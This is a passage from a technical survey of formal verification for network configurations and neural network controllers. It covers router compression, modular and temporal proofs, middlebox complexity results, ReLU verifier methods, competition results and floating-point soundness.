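Engineers configure many routers in a large network the same way. Bonsai, a tool by Beckett and colleagues, merges such routers to produce a smaller network whose stable states correspond to those of the original. It starts with the destination in one group and all other routers in another. It then splits any group whose members treat routes differently or connect to different groups, and stops when no group needs splitting.

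BGP complicates the merging because each router rejects paths that contain itself, so two routers with identical configuration files reject different paths, as in the three-router case above. Beckett and colleagues prove that the routers in a group can behave in at most as many different ways as they have local preference values, and Bonsai keeps that many copies of the merged router.

For each class of destinations, Bonsai reduced a real data centre from 197 routers to about 30, and a wide-area network from 1,086 devices to about 209. A synthetic fat tree of 1,125 routers shrank to six. A ring shrinks only by half, because the smaller network must preserve path lengths. On a real network, a Batfish query about whether one device could reach another took 77 seconds with compression, but ran out of memory after more than an hour without it.

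The smaller network preserves reachability, loops and path lengths, but not the number of alternative paths. Two independent links may be merged into one, whose failure would disconnect the smaller network but not the real one. Bonsai therefore can't be used to check the 5,051 failure cases.

Modular verification keeps every router in the model but verifies each one separately. The user gives each router an interface, which describes the routes it may hold. A solver then checks that each router's routes match its interface, assuming its neighbours' routes match theirs. Each check involves only one router and its neighbours, and the checks can run in parallel.

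*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) shows that the obvious version of this idea is unsound. For example, two routers might be linked to each other but cut off from the destination, each with the interface "holds a route to the destination". If router 2 holds a route, router 1 receives it, and vice versa. Both checks therefore succeed, and the verifier wrongly concludes that both routers can reach the destination.

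Their tool, Timepiece, prevents this circular reasoning by adding time to the interfaces. If an interface specifies that a router holds a route from step t onwards, the router must get that route from a neighbour that held one by step t − 1. The two cut-off routers hold no route at step 0, so neither can later supply the other with one. In a fat tree, the destination's switch has a route at step 0 and the farthest switches have one by step 4, so five kinds of interface are enough for a network of any size.

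Timepiece checked a route-filtering property on a fat tree of 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a machine with 96 virtual processors. A Minesweeper-style verifier, which treated the network as a whole, did not finish within two hours on 80 routers. But the whole-network method was slightly faster at checking simple reachability of one fixed destination, and Timepiece reached the two-hour limit on the larger fat trees when checking one property for every possible destination.

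Timepiece's model also assumes that all routers update simultaneously, so the two routers that prefer routes through each other never settle. Both take their direct links, then both switch to the route through the other, and both lose that route at the next step because it now loops. Real routers would almost certainly update at different times and settle.

Zhang and colleagues' tool, CB-VER, drops the assumption and allows messages to arrive late, out of order, more than once or not at all, as long as up-to-date messages keep arriving. The user describes two sets of routes for each router v. I(v) contains every route the router might hold at any time, and Q(v) contains every route it might hold once the network has settled. CB-VER checks that no message can cause a router to hold a route outside I(v) and that every route in Q(v) has the desired property.

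It then marks the link from u to v if sending any route in Q(u) along that link leaves v with a route in Q(v), whatever route v held before. If marked links lead from the origin of the routes to every router, each router v eventually holds only routes in Q(v). Zhang and colleagues proved this theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

For the two-router network, Q can be "any route to D". The direct links from D qualify, since a router that receives the direct route has at least that route. CB-VER can therefore prove that both routers end up with a route, without determining which route each one uses. It can't prove that all traffic passes the firewall, because that is false in one of the outcomes.

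The marked links can also show that a property survives link failures. If they still connect every router to the origin after any k of them are removed, the property survives any k link failures. On the 2,000-router fat tree, CB-VER showed in less than 20 seconds that the properties of interest between the switches next to the servers survive any 19 link failures, of which there are more than 10⁶⁸ combinations. Nineteen is the maximum, because each of those switches has only 20 links to the rest of the network and losing all of them could cut it off.

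CB-VER verified four properties on fat trees of up to 2,000 routers, each within 20 minutes on 16 processors. The Minesweeper-style verifier failed on one of these properties at 180 routers, even with 24 hours. But people have to write CB-VER's specifications, which took 22 to 61 lines of code per property, and Zhang and colleagues needed two or three attempts to get them right for three of the seven properties. CB-VER is sound but not complete for every routing protocol.

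### Where exhaustive checking stops

All these methods assume that a device treats a packet the same way regardless of earlier packets, but many devices don't. A common kind of firewall blocks an outside host until a host inside the network has sent it a packet. The behaviour of load balancers and caches also depends on past traffic. *Some Complexity Results for Stateful Network Verification* (Alpernas, Panda and colleagues, 2021) reports that such devices, called middleboxes, make up about a third of an enterprise network and account for more than 40 per cent of major incidents.

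Alpernas and colleagues prove that isolation is undecidable in networks of middleboxes that communicate over ordered channels of unlimited capacity. No algorithm can always give the correct answer, even if each middlebox has finitely many states and no packet ever loops. The proof shows how to run a program on such a network using counters. Each counter's value is the number of ordinary packets circulating between two middleboxes. A marker packet circulates with them, and if it arrives twice in a row, the counter is zero. Two counters are enough to run any program, and the network sends a packet to a protected host exactly when the program halts. A verifier that always decided isolation would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

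Real queues are finite, so the theorem applies only to the model, but the number of possible queue contents is still far too large to enumerate. If the verifier allows packets to overtake one another, the marker no longer works as a test for zero and the problem becomes decidable. It is then EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the number of hosts and middleboxes.

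Ignoring packet order keeps proofs valid but can produce false alarms. Alpernas and colleagues give an example with two authentication devices in a row that expect different keys. Each device admits a host only if the first packet it sees from that host carries the right key. With ordered delivery, the second device always sees the first device's key first and blocks the host. If packets can arrive out of order, the second device may see its own key first and let the host through.

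Restricting the middleboxes makes verification easier. If a device only ever becomes more permissive, like the firewall above, verification takes polynomial time. If a device may change its behaviour but never returns to an earlier one, like a switch that learns where machines are, the problem is coNP-complete. Any violation then has a short example that a SAT solver can search for, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. *Abstract Interpretation of Stateful Networks* (2017) gives a check for general middleboxes that runs in time polynomial in the size of the network, though exponential in the number of times a middlebox reads its memory per packet. The check never misses a violation, but it may fail to prove a property that holds.

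Like proofs about installed tables, these proofs don't cover delay or congestion. Minesweeper and Plankton also don't check what happens before the network settles. Prabhu and colleagues exclude temporary loops from their analysis and note that every configuration verifier of the time did the same.

A proof for up to two failures doesn't show how often more than two links fail. If each of the 100 links were down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the proof would apply about 92 per cent of the time. If each were down 0.1 per cent of the time, it would apply more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Links that share a cable duct or a power supply don't fail independently, so a realistic estimate needs data that the configuration files don't contain.

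The proofs also depend on the model matching the routers' software. Plankton can't detect faults in a manufacturer's implementation of a protocol, a limitation that Prabhu and colleagues attribute to all formal configuration verifiers. The configuration files can also be ambiguous. In *Test Coverage for Network Configurations*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2022) note that manufacturers give different meanings to the BGP statement that announces a network, and they had to assume Cisco's. Running the manufacturers' software in an emulator reduces the mismatch between model and software, but each run covers only one sequence of events.

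Even with a perfect model, engineers must decide what to check. Xu and colleagues built a tool that traces each test result back to the configuration lines that contributed to it. An existing set of three tests for Internet2 covered 26 per cent of the lines, and three more tests raised this to 43 per cent. In one scenario, testing every entry in the current tables left more than half the lines uncovered, since many lines matter only after a failure or when outside networks announce different routes. A line can also count as covered even if the test expects the wrong behaviour.

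Checks of Internet2's configuration show how much a verdict depends on the specification. The configuration appears to use a tag to mark routes that must stay inside the network. Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, who did not know the operators' intentions, inferred this rule from the configuration files and verified it with Timepiece in 38.3 seconds on a laptop. Zhang and colleagues later checked a property of the same name with CB-VER, which took 22 seconds and reported three counterexamples. When they reran Timepiece, it took 42.4 minutes and reported none because its specification left out certain locations. The counterexamples violate the property in CB-VER's model, but Zhang and colleagues caution that they may not be bugs in the deployed network, where further constraints could apply.

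## How can a neural network be verified if it contains no rules?

A neural network has no explicit rule such as "drop remote logins", but its weights define equations that a verifier can analyze. The verifier searches for an input that meets a condition P and produces an output that meets a condition Q, which describes the violation. If the query is SAT, the verifier returns such an input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer means that no such input exists, but running the network can't confirm this, so the answer depends on the verifier's reasoning being correct.

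A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers work:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.2)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.6)

y = 0.3 − h₁ + 0.5h₂

Suppose x, between 0 and 1, measures how full a queue is, and y is the change in a sender's rate. The sender should slow down whenever x is at least 0.55. P is then 0.55 ≤ x ≤ 1, Q is y ≥ 0, and the property holds if the query is UNSAT.

The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. In this example, h₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.8, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.15. The range [−0.5, 0.15] includes positive numbers, so the result is inconclusive. But y never reaches 0.15, because h₁ equals 0.35 only at x = 0.55 and h₂ equals 0.4 only at x = 1. The upper bound is too loose because interval arithmetic ignores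 that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x.

Splitting the inputs at 0.6, where the second ReLU switches on, settles the matter. From 0.55 to 0.6, h₂ is zero and h₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.4, so y lies in [−0.1, −0.05]. From 0.6 to 1, both ReLUs are active and the formula simplifies to

y = 0.3 − (x − 0.2) + 0.5(x − 0.6) = 0.2 − 0.5x,

which lies in [−0.3, −0.1]. Since y is negative in both parts, the query is UNSAT. The simplification is essential, because interval arithmetic on the right-hand part would still allow y to reach 0.1.

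Each part lies within one linear region, so the arithmetic there is exact. A larger network may have too many regions to check one by one, and verifiers differ in how they avoid checking most of them.

### Splitting cases only when necessary

*Reluplex* (2017) presents an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Each ReLU gets two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. The solver first lets b and f disagree, finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, and then tries to repair the pairs that violate f = max(0, b). On the example, a run could go like this:

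1. Since x is at least 0.55, b₁ is at least 0.35. The first ReLU is always active, so the solver replaces f₁ with x − 0.2 and gets y = 0.5 − x + 0.5f₂.
2. Simplex finds x = 0.55, f₂ = 0.1 and y = 0, which satisfy every linear constraint. But b₂ is −0.05, so f₂ should be 0.
3. Setting f₂ to 0 makes y = −0.05, which breaks the condition y ≥ 0. Raising b₂ to 0.1 instead makes x = 0.7 and y = −0.15, which breaks it too.
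4. The solver splits on the second ReLU. If it is inactive, y ≥ 0 requires x ≤ 0.5. If it is active, y ≥ 0 requires x ≤ 0.4. Both contradict x ≥ 0.55, so the query is UNSAT.

The first step avoided a split because the bounds alone showed which case applied. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to image-processing networks, notes that some ReLUs may need splitting to guarantee that the search ends, but many do not.

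The main test for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try individually. Reluplex could nevertheless analyse networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its successor, Marabou, works on the same principle.

NeuralSAT, another tool in this family, uses a technique from SAT solvers. When a set of ReLU cases leads to a contradiction, the tool records which of them caused it and never tries that combination again. If "ReLU 4 active" and "ReLU 9 inactive" together caused the contradiction, this rules out a quarter of all combinations.

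### One binary variable for each undecided ReLU

A mixed-integer solver needs a binary variable only for ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided. In the example, the first ReLU is always active, so h₁ = x − 0.2 is enough. The second ReLU is undecided. Its input t = x − 0.6 lies between −0.05 and 0.4, and a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, records the case:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ t, h₂ ≤ 0.4d, h₂ ≤ t + 0.05(1 − d).

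If d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h₂ to equal t. If d = 0, the first and third force h₂ to equal 0. The solver can then maximize y under these constraints. The maximum is −0.05, at x = 0.55, which proves the property and shows by how much it holds.

To avoid trying every combination of binary variables, the solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1. This enlarges the set of solutions, so the maximum it finds may be too high but never too low. The third and fourth inequalities together then allow h₂ to be at most (8/9)(x − 0.55), which gives

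y ≤ 0.5 − x + (4/9)(x − 0.55).

The right-hand side has a maximum of −0.05, at x = 0.55. Because this is negative, the solver doesn't have to check d = 0 and d = 1 separately. When the relaxed maximum is too high to prove the property, the solver fixes one binary variable, solves both resulting problems, and drops any branch whose maximum rules out a violation.

The numbers 0.4 and 0.05 come from the bounds on t. With bounds of −1 and 1 instead, the relaxed maximum would be about 0.19 and the solver would have to branch. Tight bounds on the neurons therefore shorten the search, so the tool alpha-beta-CROWN computes them before it uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

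### Bound propagation with branch and bound

On larger networks, alpha-beta-CROWN relies on the bounds themselves. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

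for any α between 0 and 1. The tool starts from the output and works backwards. For an upper bound on y, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It continues layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

In the example, h₁ is exactly x − 0.2, and the upper line for h₂ is (8/9)(x − 0.55). These give the same inequality that the mixed-integer solver obtained by relaxing d, which proves the property without a split. The method succeeds where interval arithmetic failed because it keeps x in the formula until the end, so the two terms can't take their worst values at different inputs.

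With α = 0, the lower bound on y is −0.5, and with α = 1 it is −0.3, which is exact. If the sender must never cut its rate by more than 0.4, only the bound from α = 1 proves that it meets this requirement. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to adjusting these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

Sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough. Suppose the claim is that y stays below 0.32 for every x from 0 to 1. It is true, since the maximum is 0.3, but the best bound from a single pass is 0.34. The tool then splits the inputs and tries again on each part:

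- From 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU is inactive, and α = 0 for the first gives y ≤ 0.3.
- From 0.5 to 1, the first ReLU is active, and the bound becomes y ≤ 0.3 − 0.6x, which is at most 0.

Both parts are below 0.32, which proves the claim. This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool keeps a list of unproved parts, removes those for which the bounds prove the claim, and splits the rest until none remain or time runs out. With several inputs, it can split the one with the widest range or the one whose range contributes most to the current bound.

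Halving each input's range once produces 1,024 parts for ten inputs and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. For networks with many inputs, verifiers often split on undecided ReLUs instead. Each split adds a condition on the ReLU's input t, either t ≥ 0 or t ≤ 0, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses to compute its bounds with the beta-CROWN method.

Propagating bounds takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. They also recommend looking for a counterexample before attempting a proof. The tool starts from many inputs and repeatedly adjusts each one to bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds no counterexample, it tries a single pass of bounds before resorting to branch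 and bound.

### Why some queries will always be slow

All these methods can take exponential time, and probably no method can avoid it, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Part of the proof of NP-completeness shows that if someone correctly guesses which ReLUs are active in a counterexample, the network reduces to a linear function, and a solver can find a matching input in polynomial time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) concludes from this kind of argument that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, not from the choice of input values.

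The other half shows that a fast verifier could solve the SAT problem, because a network can compute each "or" condition in a SAT formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1,

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network writes "not a" as 1 − a. It then adds up the results, and the sum equals the number of conditions exactly when all of them hold.

However, fractional inputs could produce a false solution. For example, no true-or-false assignment of three variables satisfies all eight possible conditions, from "a or b or c" to "not a or not b or not c", but the network counts every condition as satisfied if a, b and c are all 1/2. It therefore needs a second output that adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. For x between 0 and 1, this term is zero only at 0 and 1, so the query can exclude fractional inputs by requiring the second output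 to be zero.

The early published proofs had this kind of gap. They allowed real-valued solutions that matched no true-or-false assignment, according to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The paper repairs the argument and finds no reason to doubt the result.

Verification remains hard even when the network has a simple shape. The 2021 paper shows that the problem is NP-hard even with one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. Encoding a hard formula requires many neurons in a one-layer network and many layers in a four-neuron-wide one. These results concern the worst case, so they don't predict how long it will take to verify a particular trained network.

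### Tanh, softmax and argmax

The case splits rely on ReLU having two straight pieces. Tanh is curved everywhere, so splitting never produces an exactly linear problem, but bound propagation can still enclose the curve between straight lines. From 0 to 1, for instance, the line between the endpoints lies below tanh by at most 0.082. If the verifier halves the interval and draws a new line in each half, the gap is at most 0.023. More splits can therefore prove any property that holds with some margin, but a property that holds with no margin may stay undecided however long the verifier runs.

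*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) links exact verification of tanh networks to an open question that the logician Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with the exponential function. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide the exact problem. If the verifier may be wrong by a small tolerance, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Retraining with ReLU, as Eliyahu and colleagues did with Aurora, avoids this uncertainty.

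Softmax turns a list of scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Softmax computes each probability from all the scores, using exponentials and a division. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports softmax by enclosing it between linear bounds. The highest score always gets the highest probability, so the verifier can leave softmax out when a property concerns only which action is most likely. With two actions, "p₁ is above 0.9" also reduces to a linear condition on the scores, z₁ − z₂ > ln 9 (about 2.2), but with three or more actions the corresponding condition is not linear.

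Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a policy that picks its actions at random according to these probabilities could in principle take any action in any situation. We therefore know without running a verifier that a claim that such a policy "never" raises the bitrate during a stall is false.

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action uses argmax, which jumps from one action to another when two scores cross. Linear bounds approximate this jump poorly, but the verifier can express the choice as comparisons between scores. To prove that a policy with four action scores, z₁ to z₄, never chooses action 3, it must show that no input gives z₃ ≥ z₁, z₃ ≥ z₂ and z₃ ≥ z₄. To prove that the policy always chooses action 3, it must show that no input makes any other score at least z₃, which takes three smaller queries, one for each other action. This works for one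 decision, but if the action also determines the next observation, the verifier has to follow each possible action separately.

### Results from the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

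*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track of 3,373 queries on 467 networks. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters and the largest has 138 million. Five of the 467 networks select video bitrates.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The largest network classifies images, and some of its queries allow only a single pixel to vary. ACAS Xu has 13,000 parameters, but its queries cover ranges of flight conditions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

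Alpha-beta-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, was the second-placed verifier in 2026. The table gives the 2025 main-track results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns count wrong answers, including missing counterexamples, when counterexamples are checked with no tolerance for rounding and with a tolerance of one millionth.

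| Tool | Queries solved, no tolerance | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

Of alpha-beta-CROWN's 2,575 answers, 1,493 were proofs and 1,082 were counterexamples. With the small tolerance, it scored the maximum of 1,600 points, so no tool beat it on any of the 16 sets of queries.

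Ladner and colleagues' description of a new set of queries includes a separate experiment that shows how often the leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, fails to finish. The experiment used six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. For each of 60,000 queries, the tool had 1,000 seconds to decide whether small changes to an image could alter the classification. It settled 95 per cent and ran out of time on 2,994. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks. In one pair of networks facing the same size of change, the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts. I expect ordinarily trained networks to do worse, because their training doesn't aim at provable robustness.

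SobolBox gave the most wrong answers. It samples the network's outputs and reports UNSAT if the samples suggest that no violation exists. Its developer describes these UNSAT answers as unsound, so they are not proofs. The other tools are meant to be sound.

The error counts rise with the tolerance because more counterexamples count as valid, and each can contradict another tool's UNSAT answer. Some of the extra "errors" may be correct proofs. For example, if the largest possible y is −0.0000005, y is always negative, but a tolerance of one millionth would accept the input that produces this value as a violation. In 2026 the organizers ruled that only a counterexample that violates the original conditions exactly can overturn another tool's proof.

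A tool with no recorded errors isn't necessarily sound either. For most queries, nobody knows the right answer independently, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of queries help expose false proofs. One encodes 100 SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, so the organizers know every answer in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. In 2025 every query in it had a counterexample, so an UNSAT answer probably meant a bug. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues aim to require tools to produce a proof with every UNSAT answer.

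### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a perfect proof may not cover the network that runs on a computer, because most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that rounding makes the result depend on the number format and the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, 1 − 100,000,000 rounds to −100,000,000, so adding 100,000,000 gives 0. Adding −100,000,000 and 100,000,000 first, and then 1, gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Because of this, some counterexamples in the 2025 competition violated the property on one machine but not on another.

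*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) documents a more dangerous failure, in which rounding errors make a verifier's guarantee false. It presents an efficient search for adversarial images, which are images altered to make a classifier fail, that violate the guarantee of a complete verifier. The paper also shows that someone who can change a network's weights or structure can exploit rounding to make CROWN, the bound-propagation method underlying alpha-beta-CROWN, give wrong results. A company that verifies a network from an outside supplier therefore can't assume that rounding errors will be accidental.

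The simplest protection against rounding error is to prove the property with a margin. In the worked example, y never rises above −0.05, while rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would change it by roughly a ten-millionth, so the proof holds for any reasonable implementation. In general, the verifier has to prove that y stays below −δ, where δ is larger than the largest possible rounding error. Finding δ for a deep network requires a separate analysis, because errors in one layer carry over into the next.

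A verifier can also guard against rounding in its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its bounds then enclose the exact real-valued output, but the deployed network may produce a slightly different output that falls outside them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* therefore calls for verifiers to model both their own arithmetic and the deployed network's. Researchers have started to build such tools, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one based on mixed-integer programming.

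The 2020 paper also suggests using quantized networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small whole numbers. Whole-number arithmetic is exact as long as the numbers fit in the available bits, so the order of addition no longer matters. But quantizing a network changes the function it computes, so a proof about the original may not hold for the quantized one. If quantization turned the constant 0.3 in the worked example into 0.4, y would be 0.05 at x = 0.55 and the sender would speed up. The verifier therefore has to check the quantized network itself, which can be harder in theory. When the specification refers to individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all NP problems and probably harder ones.

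## Do the methods for forwarding rules carry over to neural controllers?

Most of the general methods carry over, but neural controllers lack the structure of real forwarding tables. That structure lets a verifier reduce billions of headers to a few hundred cases and recheck only a handful of them when a rule changes. Another advantage of forwarding tables is that engineers can state their most important properties without choosing numerical thresholds.

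### What carries over

Both kinds of verifier push whole sets of inputs through the system. Header space analysis computes exact results, while a neural verifier usually computes bounds, which it may have to tighten by splitting the input set.

SMT solvers also carry over from routing configurations to learned controllers. Minesweeper encodes a routing configuration as equations for an SMT solver, and Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of solver on learned controllers in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. Their framework, diffRL, encodes a property in a form that mixed-integer and branch-and-bound tools can also process, so they can try several tools on the same query.

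A counterexample is equally convincing in both settings, since anyone can follow the header through the tables or run the neural network on the observation. But it is less help in repairing a neural network. Kazemian and colleagues could trace a loop to one mistyped line of a configuration. An engineer who finds that Aurora speeds up under heavy loss has no such line to correct, because many weights produced the decision together. The usual remedy is to retrain the neural network and check it again.

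Verifiers can also divide both problems into smaller ones. A forwarding verifier checks each equivalence class separately. diffRL compares two runs of the same policy on related inputs and makes a separate query for each relevant pair of outputs. For example, Pensieve has six bitrates, so the second run could choose a lower bitrate than the first in 15 ways, and each can be a separate query.

Modular verification of routing is harder to carry over to neural controllers. Engineers can describe which routes a router should hold because they know what the router is for. A hidden neuron has no intended purpose, so nobody can write a similar description for it.

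### A ReLU network as a table of rules

In principle, a ReLU network is a finite table of rules. The earlier two-neuron example computes the change y in a sender's rate from x, the fullness of a queue. It is equivalent to this table:

| Input | Active ReLUs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.2 | none | y = 0.3 |
| 0.2 < x ≤ 0.6 | the first | y = 0.5 − x |
| x > 0.6 | both | y = 0.2 − 0.5x |

Each row is a linear region. As with an equivalence class, the system applies one rule to all of its members. Testing one header is enough to check its whole class, but a neural network's output still varies within a linear region, so the verifier has to solve a small linear problem for each region. Each problem is easy to solve, but the number of regions makes verification difficult.

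In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. Their example network has six hidden neurons and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). This function has three linear pieces (0, −x and −y), but the network has seven regions if each combination of active and inactive ReLUs counts as a separate region. Two other definitions give four and five regions.

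Forwarding verification involves a similar choice about which headers to group together. *Efficient Loop Detection in Forwarding Networks and Representing Atoms in a Field of Sets* (Boufkhad, Linguaglossa and colleagues, 2018) puts two headers in the same class if they match exactly the same rules. The verifier APKeep also merges headers that match different rules if each device treats them the same way.

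Merging greatly reduces the number of classes for forwarding tables. In *APKeep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared their tool with Delta-net, an older verifier that describes each class by ranges of field values. They had extended Delta-net to handle rules on several fields. On Stanford's rules, the extended version created 15 million classes and APKeep created 515.

Merging would save much less in a ReLU network. A switch has few ports, so many of its rules share an action, but two of the network's linear functions rarely have the same real-valued coefficients. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that for almost all weights, most combinations of active ReLUs that occur give different linear functions.

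### Why the table is usually too long to write

With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on along a straight line. One line divides the plane into two parts. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most k parts. A layer of 32 ReLUs therefore has at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 529 regions. For one layer of n ReLUs on d inputs, the general limit is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

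where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. With 32 ReLUs and 19 inputs, this comes to about 3.8 billion, close to the 4.3 billion combinations that 32 on-off switches allow.

Such a network with one output has only 673 parameters. The equivalent table would store 20 coefficients for each region. At four bytes per coefficient, that is about 300 gigabytes, not counting the conditions that define each region.

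Hanin and Rolnick note that the number of regions equals the limit not only in the worst case but also in any one-layer network whose weights are drawn at random from a reasonable distribution. Many of these regions may lie outside the range of inputs that a controller receives, but the verifier must determine which ones do.

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. With two hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. No fast algorithm can approximate the number even to within an exponential factor, unless common assumptions about computational complexity are false.

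It is still possible to list every region of a small network. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) describes how a mixed-integer program can list a trained network's regions, and other algorithms start in one region and move outwards to its neighbours. DeepRM's 20 neurons allow at most 1,048,576 combinations of active and inactive neurons, few enough for a computer to check one by one. Aurora's 48 neurons allow about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and Pensieve's 384 allow more than 10¹¹⁵. Because the number grows so quickly, neural verifiers use branch and bound instead of listing regions.

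### How many regions trained networks have

Deep networks typically have far fewer regions than the exponential maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that at the start of training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick extend the analysis to more dimensions. Under certain conditions on the weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

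(T × number of neurons)ᵈ / d!,

where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. The number of layers does not appear as a separate factor.

They then trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For 60 neurons in three layers, that is about 1,800 regions, whereas 60 on/off switches have more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations.

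Control policies trained by reinforcement learning behave in much the same way. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 32 to 192 neurons, mostly to move simulated robots. They took the path that the fully trained policy follows through its input space and counted how often it crosses between regions, first using that policy's regions and then those of earlier versions. Training increased the number of crossings by about 50 per cent. Larger networks had more crossings, roughly in proportion to their number of neurons.

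Cohan and colleagues found that regions were about as dense along paths of random actions as along the trained policy's own paths. They had expected training to concentrate regions where the policy operates, to allow finer control there. The tasks were mainly cyclic movements such as running, so the result may not hold for network controllers.

These results suggest that for narrow queries, where only one or two observations vary, the verifier will probably encounter tens or thousands of regions rather than billions. They help less when all the observations vary, because the average number of regions in Hanin and Rolnick's theorem still grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, as in DeepRM, the theorem gives only an upper bound of 2ⁿ for n neurons, up to a factor for volume.

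### Why real forwarding tables have so few classes

Zhang and colleagues' counts for three networks show how strongly real tables compress, though the Purdue forwarding rules are synthetic because the original data contained only access-control rules.

| Network | Forwarding rules | Access-control rules | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet2 | 126,000 | 0 | 216 |
| Stanford | 3,840 | 686 | 515 |
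| Purdue | 3,520,000 | 2,707 | 4,160 |

*Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) cites an even lower count for Stanford's access-control lists alone, with 1,584 rules producing just 21 classes. According to the UT Austin Networking Research Laboratory's *Atomic Predicates for Network Verification*, a single class in a real network typically covers a very large number of packets in many disconnected parts of the header space. Google has re-implemented the laboratory's method to verify its virtual private clouds.

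Nested address prefixes and the scarcity of rules on several fields explain part of this, as does the small number of ports.

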